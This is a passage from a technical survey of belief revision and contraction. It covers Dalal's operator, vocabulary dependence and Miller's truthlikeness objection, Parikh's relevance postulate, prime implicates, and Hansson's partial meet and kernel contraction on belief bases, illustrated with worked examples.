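Whether the theorem holds depends on the language. Horn logic, which many computer systems use because it makes reasoning fast, has "if" and "and" but only a restricted use of "or". It can express the sentences a, b and ¬a ∨ ¬b, but it can't express "exactly one of a and b", because any Horn sentence that is true when only a holds and when only b holds is also true when neither does. Falakh and colleagues therefore require the language to be able to express the set of best-ranked models. They also show that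 in some logics an operator can satisfy the postulates even though no transitive ordering generates it. This can't happen in a logic that allows any two sentences to be joined with "or". With these adjustments, they extend the theorem to every logic that defines consequence in terms of models.

### Aunt Agatha's living room

Winslett criticizes Ginsberg and David Smith's method for predicting the effects of actions. Like simple base revision, the method keeps as many of the listed sentences as possible. Winslett argues that base revision is sensitive to syntax because it confuses the state of the world with a description of it.

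Aunt Agatha's living room has two ventilation ducts in the floor. An object on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy if and only if both ducts are blocked. The television is on the floor and the newspaper is on the second duct. Agatha's robot moves the television onto the first duct. If the list of facts includes "the room is not stuffy", Ginsberg and Smith's method gives two possible outcomes: the newspaper blows off its duct and the room stays fresh, or the newspaper stays where it is and the room becomes stuffy. If we leave that sentence off the list, it still follows from the other facts, because the first duct was free before the move, but the method then gives only the second outcome. Winslett objects that the method gives derivable facts "second-class status".

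Winslett's alternative, the *possible models approach*, takes each model of the old description and changes the truth values of as few atoms as possible to make the result of the action and the fixed laws of the room true. It then collects all the resulting models. One change counts as smaller than another only if the atoms it affects are a proper subset of those the other affects. The approach gives both outcomes whether or not the list mentions stuffiness.

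In this example, an action changes the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon later called this *update* to distinguish it from revision. Winslett's complaint is convincing for actions, because the effect of the robot moving the television does not depend on how Agatha knew beforehand that the air was fresh.

The complaint is weaker if Agatha instead learns that the television has been on the first duct all along. She then has a reason to doubt that the newspaper is blocking the second duct if she had noticed the fresh air herself, but not if she had only inferred it from her belief that the first duct was free. As with Abe and Bob, the two lists reflect different reasons for her beliefs.

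### Where the ordering comes from

The models of a knowledge base show which possibilities the reasoner has ruled out, but not which of these she should reconsider first. Winslett's possible models approach doesn't determine this order either. Suppose the bird cage is on the second duct, the newspaper and a magazine are on the floor, and the robot moves the television from the first duct to the floor. The approach allows six outcomes, including some in which the bird cage moves to the first duct by itself. Winslett gets the sensible outcome, in which nothing else moves, by adding a preference for keeping objects in place over keeping the ducts blocked or the air stuffy.

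Treating all models of the news as equally good is no better than treating all remainders of a belief set alike, so Nebel concludes that logical properties alone are not enough to define a revision operation. In their overview of the field, *Belief Change*, Booth and Meyer write that theories of belief sets and theories of belief bases share this need for added structure.

Specifying the orderings by hand is laborious. With two atoms, there are thirteen ways to rank the three models in which p ∧ q is false, and other knowledge bases need their own orderings. Ten atoms give 1,024 models. A fixed rule such as Dalal's avoids this work by computing the ordering from the old models. In the 1996 survey, Nebel counts this as an advantage but finds such methods "quite inflexible", because the content of the beliefs always determines the result. A user of Dalal's operator can't mark one belief as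 a law and another as a rumor. Dalal proposed, as future work, letting people give up some atoms or sentences more easily than others.

Nebel thinks the choice of method depends on what the knowledge base is for. Changing the models as little as possible is plausible when we care about the state of the world the beliefs describe. Keeping the sentences is more reasonable when they matter in themselves, as they do in a legal code or a scientific theory that is almost correct.

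Bob is the harder case for model-based revision. Dalal's operator starts from the only model of Abe's and Bob's beliefs, in which the party supports the subsidy and Ms. Smith votes for it. After the news that the party opposes it, the nearest model is the one in which she still votes for it. Abe and Bob both reach this conclusion, so Bob gives up his belief that she votes with her party but keeps the prediction he derived from it. The same operator leaves the person with the defective device believing that its output is 5 volts. In both cases, the operator gives the same answer as simple base revision of {a, b}, as though the reasoner had listed each atom separately. The result therefore depends on which sentences we choose as atoms. Another ordering could give Bob the right answer, but by R4 Abe would then have to reach it too.

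*Belief Revision Revisited* (Madalińska-Bugaj and Łukaszewicz, 2005) says the principle seems "indisputable" at first glance, then gives a counterexample. *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases* (Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj, 2012) calls it simply "indisputable", but follows this with a similar pair of cases. Someone who sees that Tweety is a bird, and knows that birds typically fly, should stop believing that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety is not a bird. Someone who has heard that Mary is married and John is rich should still believe that John is rich after learning that Mary is not married. The two knowledge bases have the same forms as those in the device example, {p, p → q} and {p, q}.

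They respond by dividing a knowledge base into observations, rules that may have exceptions, and laws that always hold. Two knowledge bases count as equivalent only if they match in each part. The Tweety and Mary cases are no longer equivalent, because p → q is a rule in one and q is an observation in the other, and the new operator satisfies the postulate. But the result depends on which part a person puts each sentence in. If she lists "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" as an observation, the operator treats her knowledge base like {p, q}, and she goes on believing that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety is not a bird.

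## Canonical forms and the choice of atomic sentences

Dalal's operator ignores wording and division, but because it counts atoms, its results depend on vocabulary.

With p and q as atoms, it revises Abe's and Bob's shared beliefs, p ∧ q, by ¬p to get ¬p ∧ q, which means that the party will oppose the subsidy and Ms. Smith will vote for it.

If the atoms are p and r, where r again means that Ms. Smith will vote with her party (p ↔ q), the old beliefs become p ∧ r. In the nearest model of the news, p is false and r is still true, so Ms. Smith votes against the subsidy and the result is ¬p ∧ ¬q. If the atoms are instead q and r, with p defined as q ↔ r, the two models of the news are equally close.

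| Atoms | Distance to the model with only q true | Distance to the model with neither true | After learning ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | 1 | 2 | Ms. Smith votes for the subsidy |
| p, r | 2 | 1 | Ms. Smith votes against it |
| q, r | 1 | 1 | no view about her vote |

Simple base revision gave these three answers for three different lists of sentences, and here we get them from three choices of atoms. Adding atoms without dropping any can also change the answer. If we keep p and q, add r as a third atom and hold its definition fixed, the two models of the news tie at a distance of two. If we then add a fourth atom that means the same as r, Bob's answer is closer, at a distance of two rather than three. With enough added atoms, Dalal's rule can reproduce any AGM revision function.

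Dalal's fairness principle doesn't rule this out, because it covers only translations that exchange one atom for another, and here a compound sentence replaces an atom. Marquis and Schwind (2011), in *Lost in Translation*, study how robust revision operators are to various types of translation. The AGM postulates don't guarantee even the most basic non-trivial kind of language independence. Operators that count differing atoms, like Dalal's, have that basic kind, but they are robust to fewer translations than operators that treat any two different models as equally far apart.

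An operator of this last kind has a serious defect. Because it is fully independent of vocabulary, it keeps only the news when the news contradicts the old beliefs. Suppose a rule depends only on the models of the old beliefs and the models of the news, and the two sets have no model in common. Every permutation of the models amounts to some change of atoms. If we permute only the models of the news, the old beliefs and the news stay the same, so the result must stay the same too. But if the result included only some models of the news, a permutation could swap an included model with an excluded one and change the result. The result must therefore include them all. A model-based rule that retains more needs a source of preferences among models, and Dalal's rule bases its preferences on the atoms.

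### Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan

Philosophers of science faced the same problem when they asked what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý proposed in 1974 that we count the basic traits on which a description agrees with the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness, the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three, so the first description is closer to the truth.

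David Miller objected that this count depends on the language. He calls weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. A speaker whose atoms are "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe every kind of weather that we can, and would describe the true weather as hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Cold, dry and still weather is also Minnesotan and Arizonan, so that description now contains one mistake. Cold, rainy and windy weather is neither, so that description contains three, which reverses the order of the two. Miller replaces an atom with a biconditional between two atoms, the same change that turned Abe's answer into Bob's.

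Definitions alone don't show that some vocabularies are better than others. We can feel and measure heat, rain and wind separately, and "Minnesotan" looks like shorthand for a comparison between two of them, but for the other speaker "rainy" is shorthand for "hot exactly when Minnesotan". A defender of the ordinary vocabulary has to appeal to something beyond logic, such as which properties figure in causes and laws. In *Verisimilitude Vindicated*, Jiří Raclavský instead makes closeness to the truth relative to a system of concepts, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. That may be right about truthlikeness, but Abe and Bob each need one belief about the vote and would still have to decide which concepts to use.

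Naturalness doesn't settle their case either, since "Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy" and "Ms. Smith will vote with her party" are equally ordinary sentences. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) gives an example where the less obvious vocabulary works better. Parikh's children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together, so probably both are home or neither is. He uses "Uma is home" and "both are home or neither is" as atoms. At first he believes that they are together and not home. When he finds Uma at home, he keeps the belief that they are together and infers that Vikram is home too. With "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home" as atoms, Dalal's operator would instead yield the belief that Uma came back alone. Parikh's atoms are better here because he has a reason to expect the children to stay together. Choosing them conveys the same kind of information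 as listing p ↔ q in Bob's belief base.

Some theorists accept this dependence. Delgrande and Schaub (2003), in *A Consistency-Based Approach for Belief Change*, write that a language has "implicit inductive commitments", because people choose atoms whose meanings are relevant to the subject. They conclude that changing the language may naturally change the result of a revision.

### Prime implicates

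Once the vocabulary is fixed, a theorist can try to remove the effects of how a knowledge base is worded and divided into sentences. One way is to rewrite every base in a *canonical form*, a standard list of sentences that is the same for all equivalent bases, and then revise that list as a belief base.

*Prime Implicate-based Belief Revision Operators* (Bienvenu, Herzig and Qi, 2008) builds the list from clauses. A *clause* is an atom, a negated atom or several of these joined by "or". A clause is a *prime implicate* of a knowledge base if it follows from the knowledge base and no stronger clause does. The prime implicates of p ∧ q are p and q. The clause p ∨ q also follows, but it is not a prime implicate because p is stronger. The method replaces the knowledge base with its prime implicates and then applies simple base revision.

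A list of atoms and negated atoms would be simpler but would lose information, since someone who believes only p ∨ q would have an empty list. Philosophers who measure a theory's closeness to the truth by its relevant consequences face the same problem, and Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also chose clauses. The encyclopedia's entry includes language dependence among the main difficulties for their approach, and language dependence affects prime implicates for the same reason.

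The bases {a, b} and {a ∧ b} both become {a, b}, so a person with either base who learns ¬a ∨ ¬b concludes that exactly one of the two sentences is true. Abe's and Bob's bases both become {p, q}, so both men keep q when they learn ¬p. For the same reason, the person with the defective device goes on believing that the output is 5 volts. If we take p and r as atoms instead, the list becomes {p, r} and both men give Bob's original answer.

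The method doesn't always agree with Dalal's. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Bea will come to dinner (a ∨ b) and that Ann or Carl will (a ∨ c), and then learns that neither Ann nor Bea is coming. Both beliefs are prime implicates. The method keeps the second because it is consistent with the news, so the revised beliefs imply that Carl will come. Dalal's operator leaves open whether Carl will come, because the old beliefs allowed Ann to come alone, and the model in which nobody comes differs from that one in a single atom.

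Sometimes the method retains less. Suppose the base {a ∨ c, ¬b ∨ d, ¬a ∨ b} is revised by the news ¬c ∧ ¬d. The base has three further prime implicates, b ∨ c, ¬a ∨ d and c ∨ d. There are four remainders, which together allow every combination of truth values for a and b, so only the news survives. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore propose a second operator that keeps only the remainders with the most members. Here it keeps the three remainders with three members and drops the one with two, which retains ¬a ∨ b. Dalal's operator retains the stronger a ↔ b. Bienvenu and colleagues' second operator satisfies all six of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, whereas their first fails R6.

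A canonical form can also be a disjunction of conjunctions. Camilla Schwind's *Belief Base Revision as a Binary Operation on Implicant Sets* (2012) represents beliefs as a set of *implicants*, each a list of atoms and negated atoms that is enough to make the beliefs true. Schwind shows that Dalal's operator gives equivalent results for any two equivalent sets of implicants, so there is no need to compute a canonical one. Another of Schwind's operators lets users weight each atom by how reluctant they are to change their minds about it, which partly answers Nebel's complaint that distance-based methods are inflexible. But no weights on p and q can produce Bob's answer, because the distance from p ∧ q to ¬p ∧ q is the weight of p, and the distance from p ∧ q to ¬p ∧ ¬q is the weight of p plus the weight of q.

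### Two copies of the vocabulary

Delgrande and Schaub avoid both a canonical list and a measure of distance. Their method has four steps.

1. Replace every atom p in the old beliefs with a new atom p′. The renamed beliefs can't contradict the news, because they have no atoms in common with it.
2. Add as many equivalences of the form p ↔ p′ as consistency allows.
3. If there are several largest sets of equivalences, carry out the next step for each of them and keep only what the results have in common.
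4. Draw the consequences that use only the original atoms.

In their example, the old beliefs are (p ∨ q) ∧ r and the news is (¬p ∨ ¬q) ∧ ¬r. Renaming turns the old beliefs into (p′ ∨ q′) ∧ r′. The equivalences p ↔ p′ and q ↔ q′ are consistent with the renamed beliefs and the news, but r ↔ r′ is not, because r′ is true and r is false. Adding the first two equivalences carries p ∨ q over, so the revised beliefs are that exactly one of p and q is true and that r is false.

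For Abe and Bob, the renamed beliefs are p′ ∧ q′ and the news is ¬p. The equivalence for q can stay but the one for p can't, so both men keep q. For {a, b} and {a ∧ b}, the news ¬a ∨ ¬b allows either the equivalence for a or the one for b to stay, but not both. Keeping the first gives a ∧ ¬b and keeping the second gives ¬a ∧ b, so the two results share only the claim that exactly one of a and b is true. In both examples, the method revises the two belief bases in the same way.

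An earlier version of the work, Delgrande and Schaub's *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change*, shows that the method corresponds to a model-based rule by Ken Satoh, which selects the models of the news that differ from an old model in a smallest set of atoms. One set counts as smaller than another only if it is a proper subset of it, as in Winslett's approach to actions. In the example of the faulty device, either a failure of b or a joint failure of c, d and e would explain the symptoms. Dalal's operator selects the failure of b because one failure is fewer than three. Neither set of failures contains the other, so Delgrande and Schaub's method leaves both explanations open, as Reiter's theory of diagnosis does. The method fails Subexpansion as a result.

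Delgrande and Schaub also allow a reasoner to pick one largest set of equivalences instead of combining them all. This takes less computation but violates Dalal's fairness principle, since a reasoner who learns ¬a ∨ ¬b would arbitrarily conclude a ∧ ¬b or ¬a ∧ b. They think this approach might suit a land vehicle exploring a benign environment, which can correct its mistakes later, but not the controls of a nuclear reactor.

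### Splitting the language

Parikh points out that the AGM postulates allow a reasoner to discard every old belief whenever the news contradicts any of them. Someone who learns that his children aren't where he thought they were shouldn't change his mind about an election in India. Parikh makes this precise by dividing the atoms into groups. A division *splits* a belief set K if K is the set of consequences of sentences that each use atoms from only one group. With the atoms p, q, r and s, the division into {p}, {q, r} and {s} splits Cn({p ∧ (q ∨ r)}), because this belief set equals Cn({p, q ∨ r}) and contains no information about s.

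Every belief set K has exactly one finest splitting. The proof uses the fact that a division of the atoms into groups splits K if and only if combining the groups' values from different models of K always gives another model of K. For example, q → r doesn't split between q and r. It is true when both atoms are true and when both are false, but taking q from the first case and r from the second makes it false. Now suppose two different divisions both pass this test. If we mix models of K along one division and then along the other, we still get a model of K. So the division into all the overlaps between their groups also passes, and there can't be two different finest splittings.

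Parikh's relevance postulate says that news about one group of atoms should leave beliefs about the others alone. Suppose K = Cn({φ, ψ}), where φ and ψ have no atoms in common, and the news χ uses only atoms from φ's side of the division. Then

K ∗ χ = (Cn({φ}) ∗′ χ) + ψ

where ∗′ is revision within φ's part of the language. The reasoner revises φ and adds ψ back unchanged. One consequence is that unrelated pieces of news have the same effect in either order. Total discarding violates this. If a reasoner who believes p and q hears p and then ¬q, only ¬q remains, but if she hears ¬q and then p, she believes both.

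Abe and Bob have the same belief set, Cn({p, q}), which splits into {p} and {q}. The news ¬p concerns only the first group, so the postulate requires both men to keep q. This is stronger than anything in AGM, which allowed three outcomes. The postulate therefore rules out Bob's response, but only with this choice of atoms. With p and r as atoms, both men must keep r, which rules out Abe's response instead. With q and r as atoms, ¬p becomes ¬(q ↔ r), which involves both groups, so the postulate permits all three outcomes.

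The postulate can't distinguish {a, b} from {a ∧ b} either, since they have the same belief set. It also doesn't determine the result of revising by ¬a ∨ ¬b, which involves both atoms. Parikh gives a simple procedure that satisfies the postulate by discarding the content of every group that has an atom in the news, which leaves only ¬a ∨ ¬b here. Simple base revision gave that result for {a ∧ b} but not for {a, b}.

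Parikh's procedure violates Superexpansion, and Parikh doubts that the supplementary postulates should hold in general. Suppose someone believes p and ¬q and learns p → q. The procedure discards both beliefs, and if she then adds p ∨ q, she comes to believe q but has no view about p. But the two reports together are equivalent to q, and if she had learned q directly, she would have kept p. This example casts more doubt on the procedure than on the postulates. Dalal's operator satisfies the relevance postulate and all eight AGM postulates, because leaving unrelated atoms unchanged always gives the smallest distance.

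### A canonical base from the splitting

AGM's partial meet contraction can violate Parikh's criterion. In *Respecting relevance in belief change*, Makinson and Kourousias (2006) give the example of contracting Cn({p, q}) by p and keeping only Cn({p ↔ q}), which loses q even though q is irrelevant to p. The same can happen when contracting the belief base {p ↔ q, q} by p, since its remainders are {p ↔ q} and {q}.

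*Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson 2007) rewrites K as a base in which every sentence uses atoms from a single group of the finest splitting, and applies contraction to that base. Partial meet contraction then never removes an irrelevant sentence, whichever remainders the selection function picks. Suppose a remainder left out a sentence y whose group has no atom in common with the unwanted sentence x. Adding y back would make the remainder imply x. But the sentences in y's group are consistent and share no atoms with x or with the other groups, so they can't help to imply x. The remainder's other sentences would therefore imply x by themselves, so the remainder would already have implied x, which no remainder does. The paper also proves that a finest splitting exists when there are infinitely many atoms, which Parikh had shown only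 for finitely many.

This method turns both Abe's and Bob's bases into {p, q}. The only remainder of {p, q} with respect to p is {q}, so both men keep q. The method likewise turns {a ∧ b} into {a, b}.

The new base isn't fully canonical, though, because the method fixes the groups of atoms but not the sentences inside each group. In the dinner example, the beliefs a ∨ b and a ∨ c don't split, so all three atoms belong to one group. We may write its content as those two sentences or as the single sentence a ∨ (b ∧ c). If we then learn that neither Ann nor Bea is coming, we give up a ∨ b but can keep a ∨ c, which together with the news implies that Carl will come. If we wrote the single sentence, we have to give it up and can't conclude anything about Carl. Prime implicates also settle which version to use. Makinson's later paper, *Propositional relevance through letter-sharing* (2009), picks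 one version for each belief set.

### Should irrelevant beliefs always survive?

Parikh illustrates the postulate with someone who believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then finds that Susan is not beautiful. The person should keep the belief about Barbara. If the person had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the news might also affect the belief about Barbara. But the postulate treats the two cases the same way if the connection is an ordinary conditional. "If Barbara is rich, Susan is beautiful" already follows from "Susan is beautiful", so adding it leaves the belief set unchanged, and the set can still be split into separate beliefs about Barbara and Susan.

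Delgrande and Peppas (2018), in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, illustrate this objection with the example of two guests at a party. Learning that one was absent shouldn't affect the belief that the other was there if the guests are strangers, but it should if they are a couple who are always together. A person who believes that both were there has the same belief set in either case. Delgrande and Peppas also argue that a realistic language may not split. A bird in Canada and the philosopher Plato are unrelated, but a reasoner who can infer that Plato is not a bird needs sentences linking the two, and those links prevent a splitting.

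Makinson and Kourousias don't think the criterion should always hold, because someone who holds p ↔ q more firmly than q should give up q along with p. They consider it hard to justify in theory treating atoms as the only sentences that matter, though it is sometimes convenient in computing. Makinson's 2009 paper uses the same substitution of p ↔ q for an atom as above to show that relevance changes with vocabulary, and proposes that people declare certain atoms to be connected. The finest splitting that respects these declarations keeps connected atoms in one group. If Bob declares p and q connected, he adds information that his belief set doesn't contain, and the criterion no longer obliges him to keep q.

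### Splitting the ordering

Delgrande and Peppas treat relevance as a feature of the *epistemic state*, which includes both the belief set and the preferences that guide revision. In their theory, a person can assert that one group of atoms is independent of the rest under a given condition, and these assertions restrict how the person may rank the models.

In 2017, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Gerhard Brewka had already extended splitting from belief sets to epistemic states, including Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions*. A ranking function gives each model a whole number, with zero for the most plausible models and higher numbers for less plausible ones. After receiving news, a person believes whatever is true in all the lowest-numbered models where the news is true. The function splits between p and q if each model's number is the sum of one number that depends only on p and another that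 depends only on q.

We can see the effect by numbering each model according to how many sentences of a belief base are false in it.

| Model | {p, q} | {p, p ↔ q} | {p ∧ q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only p true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only q true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| neither true | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns give the same belief set, since only the top row has the number zero. If a ranking splits, the number in the bottom row must be the sum of the two above it, which is true for {p, q} but not for the other two. So under a rule that protects q only when the ranking splits, Abe must keep q after learning ¬p, but Bob may infer ¬q. If the news is instead that p and q are not both true, the column for {p, q} leads to the belief that exactly one is true, while the column for {p ∧ q} leads only to the news itself.

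Applying the requirement to orderings instead of belief sets also eases a conflict with theories of repeated revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that if later news contradicts earlier news, the result should be the same as if the person had heard only the later news. Suppose someone with no views about a distant bird comes to believe that it is red and flies (p ∧ q), then sees that it isn't red. Under Darwiche and Pearl's rule, she must give up the belief that it flies, because she wouldn't have formed it from ¬p alone, but under Parikh's postulate she must keep it, because her belief set Cn({p, q}) splits. Delgrande and Peppas credit a 2008 paper by Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremataki with showing that the two theories conflict, and Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) return to the problem in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*. If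 she accepted p ∧ q as a single report, her ranking could be the last column of the table. That ranking doesn't split, so a rule that protects q only when the ranking splits would let her drop q, as Darwiche and Pearl require.

Other recent work adds the missing connection to the language. Aguilera Ventura, Ben Naim and Herzig (2023) use *strict implication*, on which "if p, then q" means that q is true in every possible world where p is true. They extend Dalal's distance to this richer language, and their operator revises by ¬q differently depending on whether the person started from p and q or from p and "if p, then q". This doesn't violate the irrelevance of syntax, because the two bases are no longer equivalent. Both p and q can be true in the actual world without q being true in every world where p is. *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5* (2025) develops a family of such distances for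 S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity. These distances still start by counting differing atoms.

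## Revising a list of basic beliefs

Methods based on prime implicates or splitting replace a person's original sentences with a standard list, so Abe and Bob end up with the same one. Sven Ove Hansson instead asks how to change each person's original list sensibly. His *Reversing the Levi identity* (1993) extended the AGM theory to belief bases and gave postulates for contraction and two kinds of revision. Changes apply to the base A, and the belief set is whatever follows from the result.

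### Partial meet contraction on a base

AGM's definition of partial meet contraction applies to a base without alteration:

A ÷ p = ⋂ γ(A ⊥ p)

Adding a sentence is even simpler than before. The new base is A ∪ {p}, and nobody draws the consequences.

Suppose a person with the base {a, b} gives up a ∧ b. The remainders are {a} and {b}. If the selection function picks one of them, that is the new base. If it picks both, the new base is empty, because the two share no sentence. Simple base revision intersects the *consequences* of the remainders, so it would have kept a ∨ b. Hansson's contraction loses a ∨ b, which the person never listed, but its result is again a list of basic beliefs, so the next change can start from it.

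Four postulates describe this kind of contraction.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Success | If p is not a tautology, A ÷ p does not imply p. |
| Inclusion | A ÷ p ⊆ A |
| Relevance | If q is in A but not in A ÷ p, then some set A′, with A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, does not imply p but would imply it if we added q. |
| Uniformity | If exactly the same subsets of A imply p as imply q, then A ÷ p = A ÷ q. |

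Success requires that once someone gives up a belief, the remaining sentences no longer imply it. Suppose the base is {a, a → b}, where a is "the device is OK" and b is "the device's output is 5 volts." The base doesn't contain b but implies it, so giving up b means removing a or a → b.

Inclusion does not allow new sentences in the base. If the base is {a ∧ b} and the person gives up a, they cannot replace a ∧ b with the weaker sentence b, because b was not in the base. The only permitted result is the empty set, so the person also loses b, which Nebel found implausible. This happens because each listed sentence is treated as a unit that a person keeps or drops whole.

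The relevance postulate forbids dropping a sentence that plays no part in implying the one being given up. Suppose Abe, with the base {p, q}, gives up p and drops q as well. The only subsets of his base that don't imply p are the empty set and {q}, and adding q to either still doesn't yield p, so Abe must keep q. But the postulate does not require keeping as much as possible. Someone with the base {a, a → b} who gives up b may drop both sentences, because each implies b when combined with the other.

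Uniformity can require the same contraction for two sentences that are not logically equivalent. Both sentences in {a, a → b} are needed to imply b, and also to imply a ∧ b. So if a person gives up b by dropping a → b and keeping a, she must do the same when she gives up a ∧ b. AGM does not require this for the belief set Cn({a, b}), which has two remainders with respect to b and three with respect to a ∧ b.

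Two further conditions follow from those already stated. If the base doesn't imply p, giving up p changes nothing, because removing a sentence q requires a subset A′ of the base that implies p once q is added, and no subset of this base implies p. Giving up a tautology also changes nothing, because A′ must not imply the sentence being given up, and every set implies a tautology.

### Why four postulates are enough

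Hansson proved that a contraction on a base satisfies the four postulates if and only if some selection function generates it. It is easy to check that partial meet contraction satisfies them. For the other direction, suppose a contraction satisfies the postulates. To construct a selection function γ that generates it, let γ select every remainder that contains A ÷ p, for each p that isn't a tautology.

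1. At least one such remainder exists. By inclusion and success, A ÷ p is a subset of A that doesn't imply p. We can add sentences from A until any further addition would imply p, and the set we arrive at is a remainder.
2. The choice depends only on the remainders, as a selection function requires. If p and q have the same remainders, the same subsets of A imply them, and by uniformity A ÷ p = A ÷ q.
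3. The selected remainders have nothing in common beyond A ÷ p. Take any q that the contraction removed. Relevance supplies a set A′ that contains A ÷ p, doesn't imply p, and would imply p with q. Some remainder contains A′. It can't contain q, so q is not in the intersection.

Booth and Meyer note that the proof assumes only two things about the logic, that adding premises never removes a consequence and that whatever follows from a set follows from finitely many of its members. The theorem therefore holds in Horn logic without changes, whereas Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem about ordering models needed adjustments there.

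Uniformity is the most disputable of the four postulates. Garapa and Reis (2024), in *Generalized Partial Meet and Kernel Contractions*, regard it as a postulate about the irrelevance of syntax, since it identifies the sentences that a person has to treat alike. They replace the usual selection function, which depends only on the remainders, with one that also depends on the sentence being given up. Without further conditions, such a function can give different results for p and ¬¬p. Requiring only that it treat logically equivalent sentences alike gives a new class of contractions on bases, in which our person may drop the rule when she gives up b and drop a when she gives up a ∧ b. Requiring uniformity instead gives partial meet contraction again. These two requirements are equivalent on belief sets, so the choice between them matters only for bases.

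None of the four postulates connects how we treat one base with how we treat another. Zhang (2018) explains in *Choice revision on belief bases* that a single selection function can also cover all bases and give the same result whenever two of them have the same remainders. This adds one postulate, called redundancy: if we enlarge a base with sentences that each imply p, the result of giving up p stays the same. Giving up b must then have the same result for {a, a → b} and {a, a → b, b}. Giving up a can still have different results, because b doesn't imply a.

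### Kernel contraction

We can also break every argument for p. A *p-kernel* of a base is a subset that implies p and has no smaller subset that does. An *incision function* picks at least one sentence from each kernel and nothing from outside the kernels. *Kernel contraction* removes these sentences from the base. Hansson introduced the method in 1994, generalizing an earlier one by Alchourrón and Makinson.

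*On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2011) reproduces an example of Hansson's that starts from the base {p, p ∨ q, p ↔ q}. In terms of the ferry and the bridge, a reasoner believes that the ferry is running, that at least one of the two is in service, and that the ferry runs exactly when the bridge is open. She then gives up the belief that both are in service, p ∧ q. There are two kernels, {p, p ↔ q} and {p ∨ q, p ↔ q}. She can break both by removing p ↔ q, which they share, or by removing both p and p ∨ q. She can also remove more than she needs to.

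| Sentences cut | New base | Possible by partial meet contraction? |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ q | {p, p ∨ q} | yes |
| p and p ∨ q | {p ↔ q} | yes |
| p ∨ q and p ↔ q | {p} | no |
| p and p ↔ q | {p ∨ q} | no |
| all three | empty | yes |

The remainders are {p, p ∨ q} and {p ↔ q}. Partial meet contraction can return either of them or their intersection, which is empty, so it can't return {p} or {p ∨ q}.

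Both of the extra results violate relevance. In the third row, the person drops p ∨ q while keeping p. The only sets between {p} and the full base that don't imply p ∧ q are {p} and {p, p ∨ q}, and adding p ∨ q to either still doesn't imply p ∧ q. Kernel contraction satisfies a weaker condition, *core-retainment*, which drops the requirement that A′ contain A ÷ p. Here A′ can be {p ↔ q}, which implies p ∧ q once we add p ∨ q. Core-retainment therefore lets a person drop a sentence that had a part in some argument for the sentence given up, even if it wouldn't help restore that sentence given what the person has kept. If we replace relevance with core-retainment in Hansson's list, the four postulates characterize kernel contraction.

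Cutting p ∨ q while keeping p looks odd, because p still implies p ∨ q. The reasoner still believes that at least one of the two is in service, but only as a derived belief. This matters when she learns that the ferry has stopped. If her base is {p, p ∨ q}, she keeps p ∨ q and infers that the bridge is open, but if it is {p}, she has no view about the bridge. Garapa and Reis call this kind of loss undesirable. Hansson's remedy is a *smooth* incision function, which may cut a sentence only if it also cuts something from every subset of the base that implies that sentence. This excludes the third row, since cutting p ∨ q would require cutting p too. It allows the fourth, because the remaining base {p ∨ q} implies neither p nor p ↔ q. Kernel contraction is therefore more permissive than partial meet contraction even with smooth incision functions.

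Booth and colleagues found that kernel contraction can return exactly those sets that contain every sentence common to all the remainders and are subsets of at least one remainder. The remainders in the table have no sentence in common, so every subset of {p, p ∨ q} and every subset of {p ↔ q} qualifies, which gives the five results. Booth and colleagues see the agreement between two such different constructions as evidence for kernel contraction. The evidence is modest because it shows that the class is a natural one, which someone who prefers relevance to core-retainment can accept while still objecting to the third and fourth rows.

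The dispute disappears for belief sets, because applying kernel contraction to a logically closed set and closing the result gives exactly the partial meet contractions. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) explains some of the extra contractions that the kernel method allows on bases. It defines when one sentence depends on another relative to a base, in a way that corresponds to kernel contraction, and distinguishes a strong and a weak form of dependence. The weak form comes from redundancy, where the base lists sentences that its other sentences already imply.

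### Recovery

The main difference between contracting belief sets and contracting bases concerns AGM's recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If a reasoner gives up p and then accepts it again, she gets back every belief she lost. This seems right in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket.

Recovery holds for belief sets because AGM contraction by p only expands K's set of models with ones in which p is false. Adding p again removes those models and leaves the original ones. We can also show this with sentences. If q is in K, so is its consequence p → q. Because (p → q) → p is logically equivalent to p, any set that implies p with the help of p → q already implies p without it. Every remainder of K with respect to p therefore contains p → q, so contraction keeps it, and adding p again restores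 q.

A belief base usually doesn't include p → q. In the encyclopedia's example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (p) and a daughter (q). When a knowledgeable friend tells her the book is a historical novel, she gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child, p ∨ q. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. If her beliefs form a belief set, she has kept "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and the matching conditional about a daughter, so she again believes, on the basis of a novel, that Cleopatra had both. If her base is {p, q}, giving up p ∨ q removes both sentences, since each implies it. The new information then makes her base {p ∨ q}, so she believes that Cleopatra had a child but has no view about its sex.

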